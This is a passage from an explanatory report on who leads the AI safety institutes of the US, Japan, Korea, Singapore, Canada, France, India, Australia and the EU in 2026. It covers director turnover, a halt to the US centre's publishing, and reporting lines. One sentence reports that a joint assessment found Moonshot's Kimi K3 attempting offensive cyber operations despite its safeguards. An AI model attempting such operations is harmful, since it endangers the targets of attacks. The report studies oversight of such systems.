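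The two accounts are partly compatible. A new official's first week is mostly onboarding, so Burns could have started on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. The accounts differ on who made the decision and why. Commerce gave no reason for dropping a candidate it had only just chosen. The Post's account is more convincing because it explains both the decision and its timing, although it relies on anonymous sources. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, also blamed the link with Anthropic. He said Burns had given up valuable shares in the company and moved across the country for the job.

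If that was the reason Burns lost the post, it no longer applied by early September, when Lutnick told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic, which was "back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026). By then the post was vacant again.

### Chris Fall and the halt to publishing

Chris Fall, the replacement, was a much safer choice for this administration. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and had also worked at the Office of Naval Research and the White House. He came from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, where he had been a vice president for nearly four years. He had spent his career managing public science and had no obvious ties to an AI company.

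His three months in office went badly for the centre. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to offer new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency the job of designing classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this duplicated the centre's existing work.

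A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. They were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for withholding details that could serve as instructions for an attack, but a weaker one for publishing nothing.

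Members of both parties objected to the pause. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its findings helped other researchers and that businesses had learned from them about weaknesses in Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that recent evaluations of Chinese models had left out propaganda and censorship. The administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to study both and publish its findings where appropriate.

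The halt was not complete, as in July the centre and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The administration may have been more willing to approve unfavourable findings about a Chinese model, or the British partnership may have helped.

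Fall was not the main decision-maker in the biggest dispute of his tenure either. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to withdraw them. While Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7, Fall held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic then said the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Outsiders had little way to check this claim because the centre's reports were on pause.

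Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the search for a successor had begun several weeks earlier. Yet in April the department had announced him as "the next Director", without calling him acting or interim. Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted him, as it had Burns, but the evidence is much weaker in Fall's case. In October Fall became a vice president at the Washington think tank CSIS (2026), in charge of its work on economic security and technology.

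### Arvind Raman and the White House

Arvind Raman became acting director three weeks after being sworn in as director of NIST. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and is not a specialist in AI safety. His research was on atomic force microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) confirmed in September that he still led both organisations.

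In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November and apparently still had not by early December, so Raman is probably still acting director. He has already held the post longer than Fall did.

The centre changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ANSI was still using the old name on 4 September, but NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* by the end of that month, and the press was calling the centre CAISSI by 12 October. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Researchers usually use the term for systems far more capable than people, so the new name makes the centre's remit sound narrower and more futuristic than it is.

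A change in who oversees the centre matters more. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The report did not name them. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. A Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

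By November at least part of this had happened. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department, and the story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not establish whether anyone had formally changed jobs.

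### Does the reporting line threaten independence?

Critics of the arrangement start from the premise that the centre's tests are useful only if it can report unwelcome results, such as that a popular American model helps with biological weapons. Few people would dispute this, and the companies themselves benefit from a tester whose approval is credible.

The critics also assume that the White House has reasons to prefer some results to others. Trump has mostly left the industry to police itself, and some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings to please technology companies. The quarrel with Anthropic suggests that an administration could also use a harsh evaluation against a company it disliked. There is no proof that either has happened, but the motives exist, and in Anthropic's case they changed quickly.

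The evidence is strongest on whether officials could act on such motives. By most accounts the White House removed one director over his former employer, and Cairncross helped to stop the centre's public reports. An acting director who also runs NIST is poorly placed to resist, and the staff have no statute to cite. This can matter even if nobody falsifies a result, because staff who have watched a director lose his job in four days may become cautious without being told to.

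The last part of the argument is that outsiders would struggle to notice. Other researchers could repeat the centre's tests and spot a suspicious conclusion if it published its methods and results, but most of its findings stay private. This makes the halt to publishing more damaging than the reporting line alone.

The centre was never very independent, which weakens the case. The Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but the Commerce Secretary also serves the president, and Lutnick rewrote the centre's mandate in 2025 without changing whom it reported to. Kelly came directly from Biden's staff. The October plan brings the testers closer to the president's advisers, but the two groups were not strictly separated before.

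Supporters of the move say that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs the money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Prominence would also help, since the June order gave agencies with more influence some of the work that would naturally fall to the centre. If the White House is going to make the decisions anyway, it may help to have people who understand the tests take part.

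But the promised benefits are speculative. Congress controls the budget, and an informal reporting line does not require anyone to ask for more money. The British institute also moved closer to its head of government when it joined the Cabinet Office. It has kept publishing, with far more money than the American centre, so being close to political power does not necessarily ruin a testing body. The American centre would be easier to trust if it had a permanent director and could publish again, whichever office its staff reported to.

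Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for a law to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. Such a law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but it would not protect the director unless Congress also set a fixed term or limited the grounds for dismissal. A president might well resist either.

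## The heads of the institutes in Asia, Australia, Canada, France and the EU

Leadership has changed far less often at these eight bodies than in Britain or the US. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU seem to have kept their first head. Australia appointed its first in 2026. Canada, France and India do not appear to have published the name of anyone heading the whole institute.

The Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes each rely on a host body and are not independent agencies, though outsiders tend to identify each one with a single person. The host provides staff, premises and a legal identity, so a new institute can start work quickly and borrow experts. But the institute's head has to accept the host's rules and share decisions with the ministries that back the host.

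### Japan

Japan's government set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity, with Akiko Murakami as executive director. She joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in 1999, worked there on how computers process language, and later helped develop Watson, IBM's AI system. In 2021 she moved to Sompo Japan, a large insurer.

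She kept her insurance job. *Akiko Murakami*, a profile from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), lists her as both executive director of Japan's institute and chief data officer of Sompo. This is a milder conflict than Hogarth's investments in Britain, since an insurer mostly uses AI rather than building it. But Sompo could gain or lose from any guidance the Japanese institute writes for businesses.

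Murakami's authority is mainly over projects. Japan AISI (2025) describes two levels of control: a council under the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee, which she chairs, assesses the institute's projects. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part, including the Defence Ministry and RIKEN, a national research institute. She can therefore draw on far more expertise than her own staff has, but a position on policy has to be acceptable to all twelve ministries and agencies.

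Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists evaluation methods and guides first among the institute's key actions under Murakami. The government is also expanding the institute, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, and planned to offer its own generative AI platform, Gennai, to more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026. A July 2026 overview by Japan AISI (2026) lists Murakami as executive director, and she probably still is.

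### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry appointed Kim Myuhng-joo as the first director of the country's AI safety institute on 12 November 2024, for a three-year term ending 11 November 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. No American director has had a fixed term. Kim was a professor of information security and had worked on security and digital ethics for about 30 years. The institute opened two weeks after his appointment in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024).

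The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory, hosts the Korean institute. ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, had wanted a leading scholar as director and hinted that he might recruit Ha Jung-woo, who ran AI research at the internet company Naver's cloud business. The government had recently relaxed the rules for public research institutes, which made such hires easier, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. When the institute opened, The Asia Business Daily contrasted Kim's limited workforce with the British institute's staff of 130. By October 2025, Kim expected a much larger budget for 2026, which he planned to spend on testing capacity and on partnerships with firms such as Scale AI, an American data and evaluation company, Yoo reported.

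In January 2025 Kim announced his most debatable decision, that the institute would not disclose its evaluation results externally. He also said it would develop a system for managing AI risks with LG, Naver and Kakao, three of the country's main AI developers. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, he pointed out that institutes used different criteria and tools, and called international standards an important future task. Keeping results confidential fits his promise to collaborate and not to regulate, because a company has less to fear from a test if a bad result stays private. But it also means the public can't tell whether the tests have changed anything.

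Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* names Kim as director, and his term has almost a year left, so he is very probably still in office.

### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its AI safety institute. Lam Kwok Yan, the centre's executive director, also became head of the institute. Lam is a cybersecurity researcher who was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2002 to 2010. He also advised INTERPOL part-time from 2020, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI.

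A university suits the institute's research because Lam already had colleagues working on privacy and security before the institute began. Digital Trust Centre's *About us* also gives the institute the task of bringing together the rest of Singapore's researchers. A professor cannot set government policy, so the institute partners with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the sector. Vanessa Wilfred, an IMDA official who was on the institute's founding team, handles Singapore's cooperation on AI with other governments, according to Luma's *AI Governance in Singapore*.

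Singapore also chose an IMDA official, Denise Wong, for the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. The UK Government's July 2025 membership list for the report names her. Lam attended the Network's Vancouver meeting that same month, so he shares the diplomatic role.

Besides leading joint tests, his institute has argued that evaluators should pay more attention to whole AI systems. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with instructions, filters and access to customer records, and testing the model alone can miss faults in how these parts work together. In a 2026 paper, which UK AISI summarised, the institute recommends using realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result itself.

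NTU's *Our People* still lists Lam at the centre and the institute. The latest dated evidence is from 2025, so he probably remains in charge.

### Canada

The Canadian institute has two parts, and only one has publicly named leaders. One part is a government office in ISED, the industry ministry. The other is a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which received C$27 million for it, as The Logic reported. The government launched the institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Both parts use the abbreviation CAISI, which the American centre also used until this autumn.

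ISED does not appear to have published the name of a head for its office. CIFAR (2025) does not describe Elissa Strome as head of the institute, though she could easily be mistaken for the head because she is executive director of the national AI strategy at CIFAR and sits on the research programme's council.

Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis co-direct the research programme. Brooks (2024, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*) announced their appointment in December 2024, and CIFAR lists both in the role. Papernot is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning, and Régis is a law professor. Their council is unusually broad and includes Geoffrey Rockwell, a philosopher of technology who studies video games.

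They used Bengio's report to guide their choice of first research topics, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Bengio also chairs the government's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. According to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, the group works with the institute on its research priorities. Bengio has no post at the institute, but he may have had more influence on what it studies than anyone who works there. Strome said at the launch that the programme would cover AI-generated disinformation and bias. Bias is now off limits to the British institute.

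The government office takes almost the opposite view of disclosure from Kim's. In its 2026 paper on what evaluators should share, it argued that they should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons or techniques that defeat a model's safeguards.

### France

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, INESIA has no legal personality, so it is legally an arrangement between existing bodies. LNE (2025) names four: ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national computer science institute; PEReN, a government team with expertise in digital regulation; and LNE itself, the national testing laboratory. LNE had already carried out more than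 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, so France didn't need to build a new testing body.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the Prime Minister, leads INESIA with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise, according to InDiplomacy. Neither seems to have named a director for INESIA. As head of the SGDSN, Nicolas Roche is the most senior official responsible for INESIA, but he also oversees the rest of French defence and security coordination.

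Different people represent INESIA on different occasions. Agnes Delaborde, who manages a team of fifteen in LNE's AI evaluation department, appeared under INESIA's name at a conference in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025). France chose Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI at the enterprise directorate, for the panel advising Bengio.

The arrangement is cheap and quick, but nobody below the two coordinators has clear authority if the four partners disagree. The partners also have their own programmes. LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria started a €13.5 million programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems in October 2026. INESIA's joint work includes research on how AI affects the security of critical information systems, which it presented at a scientific day described in ANSSI's *Retour sur la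 journée scientifique de l'INESIA*.

INESIA has been slow to publish. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported INESIA's first publications on 7 December 2026, almost two years after the institute's launch, although a short INESIA paper had appeared alongside the Network's guidance in July. In that paper, INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to first ask which decision a test could change.

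### India

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, hosts the institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke model", in which the mission provides a central office and universities, research institutes and companies take on individual projects on safe and trusted AI. In its call for partners, IndiaAI said it wanted home-grown research on safety problems relevant to the developing world.

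India's institute has no publicly named head. The nearest equivalent is the chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, who was Abhishek Singh at the launch. Saurabh Vijay took over in June 2026, with Sudeep Shrivastava as chief operating officer, according to *Saurabh Vijay Takes Charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission, Driving AI Ecosystem* (2026). Vijay came from the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system.

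Safety is a small part of his job. The mission also provides cheap access to more than 38,000 graphics processors and has shortlisted 12 teams to build Indian foundation models, so he both promotes the country's AI developers and oversees the body meant to check their work. Ilott had a similar dual role in Britain, but the British institute had its own director under him.

In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described tools and frameworks as under development. This may be why a newspaper could urge India to set up an institute 21 months after the minister announced one. A network of partners can produce good research without a well-known director, but other governments and AI companies have no obvious person to contact.

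### Australia

Australia signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but was late to create an institute. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, his junior minister for technology, announced it in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has a budget of A$29.9 million, according to the website Failure First.

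Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, became the Australian institute's first head in May 2026, according to ABC News (2026), the Australian public broadcaster. She had worked for the Queensland government on assessing AI risks and co-written a national framework for assuring the AI that governments use. She kept her role as the air force's lead on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. Like Murakami, she has another employer with an interest in the subject, although hers is part of the state.

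Her exact title is unclear. The broadcaster's sources called her general manager of the institute, but the department called her general manager for AI governance and said her team was "working to establish" it. The post is also fairly junior. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *General Manager AI Safety Institute SES Band 1* advertisement put it in the lowest grade of the senior executive service, so there are several layers of officials between her and the minister.

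The Australian AI Safety Institute's job is to test new models and applications, support existing regulators, and try to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests, according to its *About us* page. It contributed to the Network's guidance about two months after Conroy arrived, and she probably still leads it.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the hardest to compare with the others, because it tests models, promotes the use of AI and enforces a law. The European Commission established it in January 2024 inside its digital department, DG CONNECT. Lucilla Sioli became its head in May. She is an economist who had worked for the EU since 1997 and was already the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. The Office was largely a reorganisation of the existing AI team (Kroet, 2024), so Sioli continued in her old job with far greater responsibilities.

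According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand information, require changes and impose sanctions. Sioli is a director within the Commission. Her staff can investigate a company and build a case, but she can't fine anyone on her own authority.

The Office spent its first year and a half without a head of AI safety or a chief scientific adviser, two of its most important technical leaders. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) expected news of both appointments that summer, but the posts were still empty when the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

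Matthieu Delescluse became head of the EU AI Office's safety unit in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). He has two decades of experience in digital policy. The unit already had technical specialists, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

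The scientific post took even longer to fill. The Commission had advertised it in late 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported that the adviser would lead the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, especially testing. The job went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as the EU began to enforce key parts of the Act, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He works on verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will behave as its designers intended, even when chance affects what it does. Nobody can yet prove much of this kind about a large language model, but someone used to strict standards of proof may suit an office whose findings could end up in court.

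Staffing remains a weakness. In 2026 about 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on matters such as systemic risks and evaluation methods (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). In August it advertised for 40 more staff, including engineers, lawyers and researchers on AI's social effects (De Biase, *L'AI Office si rafforza*, 2026).

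Combining testing with enforcement means the Office doesn't have to rely on companies' goodwill. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. The British institute has no such right. But a company that knows a test could lead to a penalty has reason to hand over only what the law requires. The Office has had its full powers for four months, which is too short to judge which effect is stronger.

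The Commission doesn't seem to have named a permanent representative to the Network. Sioli attended the Vancouver meeting, and the Office also has an adviser for international affairs. Juha Heikkilä, an AI adviser at the Office, represented the EU on the panel for Bengio's report, but that panel is separate from the Network.

Sioli is probably still director. IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI*, an official biography, calls her director and mentions a strategy that the Commission launched in October 2025, so she held the post at least until then. Bertuzzi wrote in December 2025 that a recent departure would probably lead to more changes among the Office's leaders, but no one has announced a successor to Sioli.
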